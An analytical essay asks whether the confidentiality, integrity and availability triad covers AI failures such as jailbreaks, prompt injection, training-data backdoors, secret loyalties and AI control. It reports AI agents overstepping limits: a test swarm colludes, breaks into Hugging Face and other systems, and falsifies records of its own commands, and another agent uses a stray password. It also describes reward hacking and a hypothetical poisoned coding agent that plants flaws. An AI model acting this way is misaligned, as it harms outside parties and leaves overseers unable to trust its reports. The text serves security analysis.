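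These facts don't refute the claim that the jailbroken agent lost its integrity, but they make it conditional. The claim holds if someone has stated what the system must refuse and if the claim is about the system's function. Without such a statement, the company knows little more than that its agent gave a surprising and unwelcome answer. The backdoor and prompt injection cases don't require one, because the company already had rules about refunds and customer records.

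### Integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modification

Banerjee and Aarne (2026) use "integrity" more narrowly and deliberately exclude jailbreaks. Their policy report, *AI Integrity*, defines AI systems with integrity as "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behavior". This covers modifications to a model's weights, its training data, and the infrastructure on which developers train and run it. The report is limited to frontier systems, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, and to the United States' national interest in them.

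One imagined attack takes place in late 2028, when AI agents write about 95 per cent of new code at the leading American technology companies. Chinese intelligence officers steal the login details of engineers at an AI developer, find out how the company filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with poisoned material that will pass the filters. The company's next coding agent is trained on this material. It works normally unless it detects signs that it is writing software for an American organisation, in which case it adds subtle flaws, few enough to look like ordinary mistakes. Banks, contractors and government agencies install the software, and the officers use the flaws to break into financial, military and industrial systems. The developer discovers the problem nine months after the attack. Because nobody can tell which code is sound, companies and agencies have to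 rewrite years of work.

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Subversion comes in degrees. A model might have a general political slant, which testers can find by asking it enough political questions. It might have a backdoor, which stays hidden until a trigger appears. The most extreme form is what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which the model schemes on the attacker's behalf in many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. They think current models are not capable enough for this but may be in the near future.

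Their evidence is strongest for backdoors. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable values, regardless of size. They use this result to calculate how accurate a filter would have to be. The 250 documents contain about 287,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). If a filter catches 99.9 per cent of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or about 287 million tokens. That is about 0.0003 per cent of the 100 trillion tokens a very large model might train on. They seem right that a filter would need to be extraordinarily accurate, but the calculation assumes that 250 documents would still suffice for a model with 5 trillion adjustable values, nearly 400 times as many as the largest model in the experiment.

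The word "secret" lets the definition cover attacks that may not be unauthorised. Poisoning public web pages, one of the main routes that Banerjee and Aarne worry about, may involve no unauthorised access to anybody's data. The contractor who publishes his doctored examples on his own website has still attacked the agent's integrity under their definition, because he has secretly changed what the model will do. They also worry that the chief executive of an AI company could build a private loyalty into its models. He may have the authority to override the company's security controls, in which case "unauthorised" would be an awkward word for what he did, but he would want to hide it.

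The backdoor fits the definition in either variant, although a travel company's refund agent is very unlike the systems Banerjee and Aarne have in mind. They also rank financially motivated criminals low among the likely attackers, because stealing a model or extorting money usually pays better than poisoning a model. They consider states the most likely to try, followed by insiders and terrorists. They also include misaligned AI agents, which might tamper with the training of their successors.

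The jailbreak falls outside the definition because the travel company's customer modified nothing. He got the instructions from the model its developer meant to release, whose refusals proved weaker than the developer hoped. In Banerjee and Aarne's example of a real attack, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on, and users could then get round the model's guardrails. Those users obtained the same kind of forbidden answer as the customer, but only theirs resulted from an integrity attack, because someone had tampered with the training beforehand. The prompt injection also seems to fall outside the definition, since an email that the agent reads while working changes neither the weights nor the training data.

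For Banerjee and Aarne, whether a model's behaviour counts as a loss of integrity depends on how the model came to behave that way. A political slant that a foreign agency planted is a loss of integrity, while an identical slant that the model absorbed from ordinary newspapers is not. Someone who cares only about the slant will find this odd. The advantage is that investigators know how to look for tampering, and they can do so without agreeing on what a neutral answer to a political question would be, which Banerjee and Aarne admit is contested.

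They propose four kinds of defence, and the first two follow directly from the definition. Developers should protect the infrastructure by controlling who can change the weights and training data and by keeping tamper-proof records of changes. They should also audit the data, filtering out poison and recording where the data came from. Comparing the weights with a fingerprint will expose a swapped model, but the weights change constantly during training, so there is no fixed version to compare them with. Developers should therefore also examine the finished model, both by testing its behaviour and by analysing its weights. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that behavioural tests alone will find backdoors.

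Their remaining defence is AI control, the practice of monitoring and restricting a model on the assumption that it may already be compromised. AI control also covers harmful output that no attacker caused, which falls outside the definition. A monitor can stop the travel agent from sending records to an unknown address whether the cause is a poisoned model, a hostile email or a mistake.

The recommendations are for the American government. It should organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test the developers' infrastructure and private security companies try to poison frontier models. NIST should write voluntary security frameworks for the whole life of an AI system. The Department of Homeland Security should set up a centre for developers and security agencies to exchange information about threats. The government's advanced research agencies should recruit three programme managers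 to work on detecting subverted models, securing infrastructure and AI control. Apart from the work on control, none of this would do much directly about jailbreaks. This is reasonable for a report about hidden sabotage, but a company could follow the advice faithfully, announce that its models have integrity, and still have models that any patient customer can jailbreak.

### A dangerous answer as a leak

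If the guardrail protects something, as the spam filter did in Barreno and colleagues' account, it should be possible to say what. One answer is information that the model has absorbed and its developer does not want to give out. The refusals are meant to stop the model from revealing it. When the customer gets his dangerous instructions, restricted knowledge reaches someone who should not have it, which sounds like a loss of confidentiality. Glukhov and colleagues developed this view of harmful answers in papers from 2023 and 2024.

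A jailbreak changes no stored data, and it can come from an authorised user who writes in valid English. These facts make it hard to count as a loss of integrity, but a loss of confidentiality can occur under the same conditions. Treating a jailbreak as a leak also fits it into the triad without a new property, whereas NIST's scheme for attacks on AI gives misuse its own category.

Much of the dangerous knowledge is already public, which makes it hard to call its release a loss of confidentiality. Confidentiality normally protects information that somebody controls, as a company controls who may see its customer records. No developer controls chemistry in this way, and it is strange to say that instructions leaked if they are in a library book and the model learned them from a public website. *SoK* defines confidentiality with respect to the model or its training data. Under that definition,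 a private medical record that surfaces in an answer is clearly a breach, but repeating a paragraph from a public web page discloses nothing hidden, even though it is also in the training data. The Exchange's remark about poison recipes that other AI systems would also supply raises the same problem for treating harmful output as a leak.

A defender can reply that a collection may be sensitive even if its parts are not. Each of the travel company's customers may have told friends online when she will be away, but a single list of every customer's address and dates of absence would still help burglars, and the company would be right to keep it confidential. In the same way, a model may gather scattered facts, put them in order, leave out the errors and explain the difficult step to a beginner, which gives the customer more than any public page contained. This is a good reply where the model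 really adds something. The question then becomes how much easier the answer made the task for this person, compared with what he could have found by himself. That is an unusual question for confidentiality, because the company does not ask how much someone benefited from receiving a customer's home address before deciding whether the address leaked. It is also slightly odd to call the collection a secret when nobody had put it together until the customer asked for it.

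Whether harmful output counts as a broken guardrail or a leak matters in practice when the instructions it contains are wrong. Suppose the customer gets past the refusals and the agent confidently gives him a procedure that could never work. Qi and colleagues would count this as a security failure because the guardrail failed. If the output is treated as a breach of confidentiality, there may be no failure to count, since he received no dangerous knowledge.

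The verdicts reverse if the attacker never breaks a refusal. He could ask a dozen questions on different days, each of which the developer would be happy for the model to answer, and combine the answers himself. The guardrail works every time, yet he still gets the knowledge it was meant to keep from him. A developer who tests only whether the model refuses forbidden requests will not notice this attack.

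The confidentiality reading also doesn't cover jailbreaks that extract no knowledge. If the customer had used his hour to make the agent write abuse, or a hundred fake reviews of a rival hotel, the guardrail would have failed in the same way, but the agent would have disclosed no secret.

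## Errors and misaligned actions with no attacker, counted as a loss of integrity

Barreno and colleagues, the OWASP AI Exchange, and Banerjee and Aarne all require an attacker for a loss of integrity. Bruce Schneier equates integrity with correctness, so by his definition a system can lose integrity through a mistake, with no attacker involved. The agent that invented a refund rule would then have had a security failure, and perhaps so would the agent that used a stray password to clear its backlog.

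### Schneier's argument

According to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), Schneier told a security conference in San Francisco in March 2026 that the industry had neglected integrity for far too long. He said the web of the dot-com years focused on availability, because companies wanted to get everything online quickly, while today's web emphasises confidentiality through encryption and access controls. He expects the next web to be decentralised and driven by AI, and to depend on integrity, because somebody has to ensure that the data AI systems take in are correct, uncorrupted and complete.

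Schneier's main example involved no AI. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that knocked out Windows machines around the world, many of them at airlines. Schneier asked whether this was a cyber incident, given that "there was no malicious actor", and answered that it was "definitely an integrity failure". He added that he regards integrity failures as security failures if they cause widespread harm. Without that addition, someone could agree that the update lacked integrity and still treat it as a software-testing problem. Schneier counts it as a security failure because of the damage it did, whereas NIST considers damage only when rating a loss it has already identified on other grounds.

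He also cited the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which attackers secretly changed the company's updates before customers installed them. A check for unauthorised changes could have exposed that attack, but it would have passed CrowdStrike's faulty update, because CrowdStrike had made the change itself.

Schneier said that integrity "is about being correct" and that it is also "the guarantee that data won't be altered". These are separate meanings, and his examples are just as varied. Checksums and digital signatures detect alterations. Word's undo button and a computer's restart return a system to an earlier state, whatever went wrong. Copy editing and peer review are ways to find mistakes in work that nobody has tampered with. He has also revived "integrous", which the *Oxford English Dictionary* lists as obsolete, as an adjective for systems with integrity.

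In his view, AI makes this urgent because computers increasingly have "write access to the world", which makes correctness "paramount". Without integrity, he said, "you get the wrong braking distance, the wrong grid response". A car that brakes too late can hit a pedestrian whether someone put a misleading sticker on a road sign or the software misjudged a wet road.

Yet most of the remedies he listed guard against bad input or limit what a program may do, such as authenticating sources, validating data, giving each program only the privileges it needs, and separating content from commands inside AI systems. These would help against the hostile email but do little for the customer with the sixty-day promise, because the company's terms were authentic and the agent made up the rule.

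### Reward hacking, misalignment and semantic integrity

An earlier essay, *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025), describes an AI agent as repeating four steps until it finishes its task: observe, orient, decide and act. The US Air Force colonel John Boyd developed this cycle for fighter pilots. The essay lists the risks at each step, and those at the "decide" step include reward hacking and objective misalignment, neither of which needs an attacker.

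Developers train agents partly by scoring what they do. Reward hacking means getting the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. If the travel company scored its agent on the number of complaints closed, the agent might learn to close complaints without reading them. Objective misalignment is broader and covers any misaligned goal.

Raghavan and Schneier say little more about either. Nearly all of the essay concerns adversaries who feed agents hostile text or poison their training data. Even when discussing the "decide" step, they turn next to how someone can manipulate a model into trusting malicious sources. The essay therefore only weakly supports counting misalignment as a loss of integrity when nobody has attacked the agent.

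Their call for "semantic integrity" applies more directly to honest mistakes. They explain it as verifying "not just data but interpretation", and context as well as content. A checksum can show that the file of refund terms reached the agent intact, but not that the agent understood that a clause about cancelled flights doesn't apply to a customer who falls ill. Semantic integrity would cover such a misreading, whether or not an attacker caused it.

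Raghavan and Schneier point out that integrity also requires more than accurate reading, since an agent can interpret bad input perfectly and still produce corrupt output. They don't claim to know how anyone could verify integrity, and ask, "How do you checksum a thought?" They doubt that an AI system can check itself, because the checking would depend on the same mechanisms that may have gone wrong. They also think a designer can have only two of three qualities (fast, smart and secure), and that current agents are fast and smart but not secure.

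### Five layers of integrity

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, stretch the word "integrity" further. They argue that AI safety concentrates on shocking outputs and neglects quieter failures, which they sort into five layers of integrity. They present the layers as a way to organise existing research and make no claim about how common the failures are. The word "integrity" adds much more to some layers than to others.

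Epistemic integrity concerns whether a system represents evidence and uncertainty faithfully enough for people to judge how far to rely on it. The term is useful here because it separates this quality from accuracy. An agent that guesses the right deadline and presents it as company policy lacks epistemic integrity, even though its answer is correct. An agent can also have epistemic integrity without having an answer, for example if it tells the customer it can't find a rule on illness and passes her to a colleague. The navigation engineers' definition, which requires a warning when information is unfit to use, is based on a similar idea.

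Control integrity concerns whether instructions, permissions and limits on action hold when a system faces hostile input, is under pressure to optimise a score, or uses tools on its own. This comes closest to the security sense of integrity, because a failure involves crossing a boundary. Kasneci and Kasneci put prompt injection and reward hacking in the same layer, so a failure can be classified without establishing whether an outsider or the system's training caused it.

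Temporal integrity concerns whether a system stays safe over long conversations, across sessions and through updates. "Integrity" has its traditional meaning when applied to an agent's stored memory, because a false entry is corrupted data that the agent will treat as fact in later sessions. When a system gradually becomes less safe, calling this a loss of temporal integrity adds little to the description.

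Organisational integrity concerns the institution around the system, which must remain able to audit the system, override it and assign responsibility. Kasneci and Kasneci give the example of a reviewer who approves the system's recommendations without the time or authority to reject them. Even if every recommendation were correct, the organisation would have lost its ability to notice a wrong one.

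Ecosystem integrity concerns the wider information environment, which may become less diverse as AI-written text fills the web and new models train on it. "Integrity" here means something like wholeness, as in the integrity of a wetland, since nobody is changing a record without permission and nobody has authority over the whole environment.

Correctness is different from each of these layers. Kasneci and Kasneci observe that letting a model look things up in documents may make it more accurate but weaken its control integrity, because the documents can contain hostile instructions. This trade-off is hard to describe if "integrity" means correctness.

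### Integrity, reliability and safety

If integrity means correctness, an agent loses it whenever it misspells a name, adds up an invoice wrongly or sends a passenger to the wrong terminal. Every defect then counts as a security failure, so the term no longer distinguishes security from quality. A working group at the 1989 meeting on data integrity made a similar complaint about Courtney's broad definition.

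The distinction matters in practice because attackers adapt. If the agent answers one refund question in ten thousand wrongly, the company can estimate what those errors will cost and decide whether to accept them. But an attacker who discovers which question produces the wrong answer will ask it every time, so the company can no longer estimate its losses from the error rate among ordinary customers.

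Engineers already have other words for the wider idea. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out definitions that grew from work begun in 1980 by a joint committee of specialists in fault tolerance. Their general term is dependability, the ability to deliver service that others can justifiably trust. Its attributes include:

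- availability, "readiness for correct service"
- reliability, "continuity of correct service"
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, the "absence of improper system alterations"

Avižienis and colleagues include correctness in their definitions of availability and reliability, but not in their definition of integrity. They define security as the combination of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and in that context they narrow "improper" to "unauthorized".

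Under these definitions, Schneier is partly right about CrowdStrike. The defective update altered customers' machines, arguably improperly, so integrity failed in the broader sense. It did not fail in the security sense, because customers had authorised CrowdStrike to update their machines. The machines also stopped working, which the triad already covers as a loss of availability, so the incident is a weaker reason to widen "integrity" than it first seems.

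Schneier also described integrity as what makes IT systems trustworthy, which is close to what Avižienis and colleagues call dependability. The word can be used in this broader sense, but people who investigate tampering would then need another word for the absence of improper alterations.

### Replies to the objection

Schneier's remark about write access suggests a good reply, because an agent's mistakes can change somebody's records. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber says that an agent with a goal, tools and some access will sometimes delete data, change a configuration or bypass a control without anyone intending it. Sometimes it will then report that everything went fine. Deleting data is an alteration, so the narrower definition of integrity can cover it without relying on correctness.

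This reply works only for outputs that change something, and only if somebody has stated which changes the agent may make. ITPro distinguishes what an agent is allowed to do from what it is capable of doing. If the travel agent pays a refund that the terms forbid, the payment is unauthorised even though the payment tool accepts it, because company policy says that refunds must follow the terms. The reply therefore shows that agents often cause integrity losses without an attacker, which is a weaker claim than Schneier's that integrity is correctness.

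Another reply is that the victim has the same recovery work whatever the cause. If someone overwrites a hotel's records, the hotel has to find the damage, restore the records and change its passwords, whether the culprit was a thief, a careless clerk or an AI agent. Malice is not part of NIST's definitions, so an employee who accidentally emails the customer list to the wrong address has caused a loss of confidentiality.

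That is a strong argument against requiring an attacker, but it doesn't show that every costly mistake is a security failure. The customer who relied on the sixty-day rule would have lost the same amount if a human clerk had misremembered the terms, and few people would call that a security breach. Equal losses can justify classing two cases as security failures only if at least one of them already is one.

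### The invented rule and the hotel group's password

Schneier's definition covers the invented rule because the agent's answer was incorrect. Semantic integrity would cover it too, as would Clark and Wilson's external consistency if the answer counts as data. Kasneci and Kasneci's epistemic integrity describes the fault best, because the agent's confidence was as much at fault as its error. Under the dependability taxonomy, this was a reliability failure, because the agent delivered incorrect service and nobody had improperly altered the agent.

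The reply about write access doesn't apply at first, because the agent only wrote a sentence to a customer. It applies if the agent later pays her claim, since money would then have moved against the published terms. Calling the promise itself an unauthorised change seems strained. Only staff may change the company's terms, and if the company honours the promise, the agent has in effect created a term for one customer. But the file is unaltered, and the company can choose not to honour the promise. The agent's failure is better described as a lack of reliability.

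The hotel group lost integrity even under the narrowest definition, so the dispute over correctness hardly matters for its claims. It is less clear whether the travel company's own system lost integrity too. Schneier would presumably say yes, because the agent made a wrong decision. Kasneci and Kasneci would call it a failure of control integrity, and some researchers on agents speak of goal integrity. Avižienis and colleagues say a service can also fail because its specification "did not adequately describe the system function", which fits a manager who asked for cleared claims and never thought to rule out using other people's passwords. But they treat this as a service failure, separate from a loss of integrity.

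In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues defined intruders as malicious entities, including other systems, that try to exceed their authority to alter a service or reach confidential information. The agent fits this definition in every respect except malice. Avižienis and colleagues also expected some future challenges to come from the unforeseen "emergent properties" of complex systems, and gave HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as their example.

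### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some safeguards to do so. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. The agents ran in isolated environments, and some had tasks that turned out to be impossible.

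METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents then communicated with one another against OpenAI's intentions, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They already had a way to work out the flags, but expected the scoring program to disqualify them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its scoring program never made the check they expected, so the attack gained them nothing. It calls the behaviour reward hacking and compares it with a program that learned to collect the same targets over and over in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race.

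No human directed the attack, so the incident tests how the triad applies without an attacker in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) contain enough detail to assess each party's losses.

| Party | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Lost: production credentials, limited internal data, four private code repositories | Lost in internal systems: agents ran commands on 41 production workers and modified a private code repository | No reported outage, though the company rebuilt compromised machines |
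| A customer of Modal, a cloud company | No specific loss reported | Lost: agents took control of its application | No reported outage |
| "Organization 1", an unnamed service | No evidence of loss beyond one user's account | No evidence of loss beyond one user's account | No evidence of loss beyond one user's account |
| OpenAI's research systems | Lost: a secret signing key and access to other secrets | Lost: unauthorised administrator accounts and altered stored software | Lost: an outage of an internal software service in early July |
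| OpenAI's customers | No effect reported | No effect reported | No effect reported |

Hugging Face's loss of integrity was limited. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets, and verified that its published software was clean. The agents' change to the private repository never reached a release.

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had revoked credentials, rebuilt machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not which model they used, and guessed that the model was jailbroken or unrestricted. Its losses stayed the same when the explanation turned out to be a misaligned test. This supports the reply about victims, because the company had to act before anybody could have told it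 whether there was an adversary.

The losses in OpenAI's own row were to its research infrastructure. Agents had been overloading an internal service that supplies software packages, and it became unavailable on 4 July, days before the attack on Hugging Face. They later replaced a trusted item in the service's store with one of their own, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload used the substitute. By 19 July they had administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on its products. These are OpenAI's findings, and outside advisers validated the main ones. METR's investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure.

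METR did find another loss of integrity at OpenAI. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of what they did, always on a small scale. The record would show one command when the agent had run another. Such an entry is false from the moment the system writes it, so a definition of integrity that covers only changes to stored data could miss it. Requiring external consistency would catch it, because the record doesn't match the event. These falsified records are a better argument than CrowdStrike's update for including agreement with the facts in the definition of integrity.

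Whether the agents themselves lost integrity is harder to settle. If a system has integrity whenever nobody has manipulated it, the agents seem to have kept theirs, since no outsider interfered with them. But they influenced one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, then ran it after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The OWASP AI Exchange would call that message a prompt injection if a stranger had sent it, but the sender was another agent in the same test, with no authority to give permission. An intended function clearly failed, and something like unauthorised manipulation occurred, but no outside party did it.

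It is also unclear whether the agents acted with malice. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said early on that its models had no malicious intent, and Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents that took part wanted a passing score and had no evident wish to hurt Hugging Face, but many human burglars also have no wish to hurt their victims. OpenAI's later account includes recorded reasoning in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and noted that it was using a leaked credential against an outside company. Other agents declined to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". So at least some of the agents that took part had noticed that they were probably exceeding their authority, which makes it harder to treat the attack as an accident like CrowdStrike's.

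The broader view of integrity might have helped OpenAI respond sooner. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have, and OpenAI now says that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. Nothing had visibly broken, so someone looking only for stolen or damaged data could have overlooked the problem. Asking whether the agents were doing what OpenAI intended would have given a reason to stop the work. But the older definition, properly applied, would also have given OpenAI cause for alarm. OpenAI controlled those systems and hadn't allowed the agents to communicate or go online, so the activity was already unauthorised by Saltzer and Schroeder's test.

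## Adding safety, misuse or trust as further properties

A security team can add properties to the triad to cover an agent's behaviour, instead of stretching the meaning of "integrity". People were extending the triad well before AI agents became a concern. In 1998, Donn Parker proposed six elements of information security, adding possession, authenticity and utility to the original three.

### Parker's six elements and four tests for a new property

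Each of Parker's additions describes a loss that the triad seems to miss. If a thief steals a sealed envelope containing a bank card and its PIN, the PIN stays confidential until he opens it, but the owner has lost possession of it. Utility fails if someone encrypts a file and then loses the key. The file is still secret, unaltered and on the disk, but nobody can use it. Authenticity means that information is genuine and conforms to reality.

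Parker defines information with integrity as whole, sound and unimpaired, but "not necessarily correct". He puts correctness under authenticity, while Schneier puts it under integrity. The agent's sixty-day refund rule would be complete and undamaged but false, so it looks like a failure of authenticity in Parker's scheme.

Parker also held that the elements on his list are atomic, meaning that none breaks down into smaller parts, and that they don't overlap. One event can still breach several of them. For example, a burglar who takes the only copy of the payroll deprives the company of both possession and availability, which are different losses.

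Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, lists six properties of trustworthy computing and seven more for AI, and acknowledges that they overlap. For example, she lists security and availability separately, although the triad treats availability as part of security. Overlap does little harm in a list of desirable properties, but it does more harm in a list for classifying incidents, because two investigators can correctly file the same event under different headings.

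Parker's claim suggests two tests for any proposed addition, and the triad's practical purpose suggests two more:

- The property can fail while confidentiality, integrity and availability all hold.
- Someone can define it without mentioning the other properties.
- Someone can check whether a given system has it.
- Adding it changes what a defender does.

Utility is an example of how the tests work and how hard some cases are to decide. A critic can say that an encrypted file whose key is lost is unavailable, so utility never fails without availability failing too. Parker's defenders can reply that the remedies differ. A backup of the encrypted file protects against a broken disk, but only a spare copy of the key protects against losing the key.

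### Safety in control rooms

Safety is the most popular candidate for a fourth property. ComplianceForge, which sells security policy templates, says that it published a model called CIAS (confidentiality, integrity, availability and safety) in 2017. Its *Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (CIA) Triad Is Outdated* gives three reasons for adding safety: everyday devices with computers inside them, operational technology (the computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery), and the rise of AI and autonomous systems. The company has a commercial interest, but its point about machinery is a good one. If a computer controls something that can crush or burn people, protecting only its data misses the main danger.

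In this setting, safety means that the equipment doesn't injure people or wreck its surroundings, which is close to Avižienis and colleagues' definition.

Suppose a computer regulates the pressure in a chemical tank. Nobody has stolen its data or altered its program, and it responds instantly. But the engineer who programmed it set the pressure limit higher than the tank can bear, and the tank bursts. Safety has failed even though the triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability held, at least if integrity means freedom from improper change. Engineers can also describe this failure without the triad. They can check for it because they can work out the pressure at which the tank will fail, and they can fit a mechanical relief valve that opens at a set pressure whatever the computer does.

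Safety can also conflict with the other goals. A plant that shuts down whenever a sensor gives an odd reading will hurt fewer people but be available less often. A defender who considered only confidentiality, integrity and availability would count each shutdown as a loss. One widely used scheme for scoring the severity of vulnerabilities now has a separate entry for safety.

Safety passes all four tests in a chemical plant, which makes it a distinct property but doesn't settle whether it belongs on a list of *security* properties. Qi and colleagues point out that aviation, nuclear energy, chemistry and power grids have historically kept safety and security apart. Nuclear negotiators dealt with the two separately, which led to separate laws, policies and ways of sharing information. The International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the two communities would gain from working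 together more. Research funding for AI has been divided in a similar way. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded research on defending those systems against adversaries. CIAS departs from the practice of industries with long experience of both goals, which mostly gave each its own list.

### Safety in conversations

The tank has a pressure gauge, but it is much harder to find an equivalent for the jailbreak, in which a customer spent an hour coaxing dangerous instructions out of the travel company's agent. Wing explains safety with the question "Does the system do no harm?", and nobody can answer that by looking at the agent's reply, because any harm would come later, through the customer's own actions.

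A developer can make safety practical to check by treating certain kinds of output as unsafe in themselves, much as a factory forbids smoking near solvents without waiting for a fire. A reviewer can then compare each reply with the list of forbidden kinds. But this changes the property from "nobody comes to harm" to "the agent doesn't produce anything on the list", which is closer to a rule about guardrails.

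Some evidence suggests that language models, too, can become safer without becoming more secure. According to Qi and colleagues, training models to follow human preferences and filtering their inputs and outputs reduce accidental harm, but jailbreaks easily get round the training and adversarial inputs can fool the filters. They compare this with image recognition, where a defence that attackers had already beaten still helped models cope with ordinary distortions in pictures. A company could therefore have an agent that rarely harms honest customers but never withstands a dishonest one, and a single score for "safe behaviour" would hide this difference.

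Of the six cases, the harmful order to offer only vouchers where the law required cash most clearly supports adding a property to the triad, because confidentiality, integrity and availability all held throughout from the company's side. But safety in the control-room sense doesn't cover this case, since nobody was injured and losing a fare is not catastrophic.

Under Wing's broader question, the customers were harmed. But safety defined this broadly also covers cases that nobody wants to call safety failures, such as a customer who misses the deadline and is worse off because lawful terms allow no refund. Telling the two kinds of case apart requires appealing to the law, because the word "safety" doesn't contain that standard.

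The company's security staff are also badly placed to enforce a safety goal. The owner of a chemical plant usually doesn't want it to explode, so the plant's own engineers can be trusted with a fair amount of the checking. Here the company gave the order and benefits from it, so adding safety to its goals would require its defenders to protect customers from their own employer.

These problems don't arise for agents that operate machinery. If a company let an agent control the tank, the engineers would want the same pressure limit and relief valve as before. Safety carries over well when an agent's actions have physical effects with known limits, and less well the more the effects depend on what people do with the agent's words.

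### Misuse as a fourth goal for attackers

The most influential addition for AI is misuse, which appears in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts these attacks by the attacker's goal. For predictive systems, such as image classifiers, the goals are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. ("Privacy" here also covers the secrecy of a model's weights, which traditional security would call confidentiality.) For generative systems, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse enablement. According to Cisco, the previous edition had already added misuse for generative AI.

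By the taxonomy's definition, a misuse attacker sets out to get round the technical limits that the owner of a generative system has placed on how people may use it. One such limit might be meant to prevent output that could harm others. Technical restrictions include the operator's standing instructions and the training that teaches a model to refuse.

Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons for the misuse category. First, as models became more capable, developers had to build in protections against harmful uses, and attackers then began to target those protections. Second, although developers forbid different things, attackers tend to get past the restrictions in similar ways, so NIST can catalogue the attacks without deciding which uses of a model are harmful.

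The taxonomy records what attackers want, so "misuse" names a failure, and the matching property would be something like "the owner's restrictions hold". Whether this property can fail while integrity holds depends on how integrity is defined. In the taxonomy's glossary, an integrity violation forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce what the attacker wants. If refusing dangerous requests is one of the agent's intended objectives, the jailbreak is already an integrity violation and misuse adds nothing. *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides by the taxonomy's lead author, instead states that integrity violations "cause incorrect model output". Under that wording, misuse can occur without an integrity violation, since the instructions the customer obtains may be dangerous because they are correct.

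A better case for separate failure doesn't involve a conversation. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and allows anyone to modify them. Someone downloads a copy and trains it further until it stops refusing, which the taxonomy calls fine-tuning circumvention. Integrity does not seem to have failed, since he altered only his own copy, with permission, and the developer's file is intact. Yet he has removed the developer's restriction and can now get whatever it was meant to prevent.

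The definition of misuse enablement doesn't mention the other goals, so it passes that test easily. It is harder to check whether a model's restrictions prevent misuse. Vassilev and colleagues list several public jailbreak benchmarks, such as JailbreakBench and HarmBench, which developers can use to measure how often attacks succeed. But they also warn that no proofs of security exist for the widely used learning algorithms, and that many defences are used simply because they seem to work. A benchmark can therefore show that the restrictions fail, but not that they will hold against an attack nobody has tried.

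Adding misuse as a property changes what defenders do. It gives a team a reason to hire people to try to talk its own chatbot into producing harmful output, a reason it would not have if it protected only records, weights and uptime.

NIST's definition of misuse is narrower than the ordinary meaning of the word. The company that ordered its agent to mislead customers was misusing the agent in the ordinary sense, but not under NIST's definition, because the company circumvented no restriction that the system's owner had imposed. The agent that invented a refund rule also falls outside the taxonomy, which excludes flaws such as inaccuracy that cause failures without an attacker. Alignment researchers could misread the taxonomy's index entry "Misaligned Outputs", listed under integrity. It refers to outputs caused by an attacker, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, and not to a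 model that pursues the wrong goals by itself.

### Trust and autonomy

*CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) proposes adding trust and autonomy for systems that make claims and influence decisions. Trust is justified confidence in an AI system's claims when someone may be manipulating the system. Autonomy means that people keep their independent judgement when they work with such a system. Aydin also reinterprets confidentiality, integrity and availability, so that integrity, for example, includes accurate reasoning despite hostile input.

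That reinterpretation makes trust hard to separate from integrity. One of Aydin's examples of a threat to trust is a model that accepts an error planted in its context and repeats it as fact. This also breaches integrity in its enlarged sense, because hostile input has corrupted the model's reasoning. Another example, a model that makes up citations, fits the idea of trust better, but it needs no attacker, and the definition of trust refers to adversarial manipulation. Trust does give defenders something to do, such as recording where each claim came from and checking it against an independent source, but it does poorly on the tests for separate failure and separate definition.

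Autonomy is a better candidate for a further property. A manager might approve every refund the agent recommends without reading the claim. If the recommendations are all correct, no record is wrong and no secret has leaked, but the manager has stopped using his own judgment. The company could check for this by slipping in a few bad recommendations and seeing whether he notices. It could also change the approval screen to make him pause and confirm his decision, which is one of Aydin's suggestions.

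The evidence for the framework comes from two studies. In one, an experiment with 151 people, a three-minute lesson called "Think First, Verify Always" improved security-related decisions by 7.87 percentage points overall. This result gives autonomy some practical support, since it suggests that training can strengthen people's judgement, at least for a short time.

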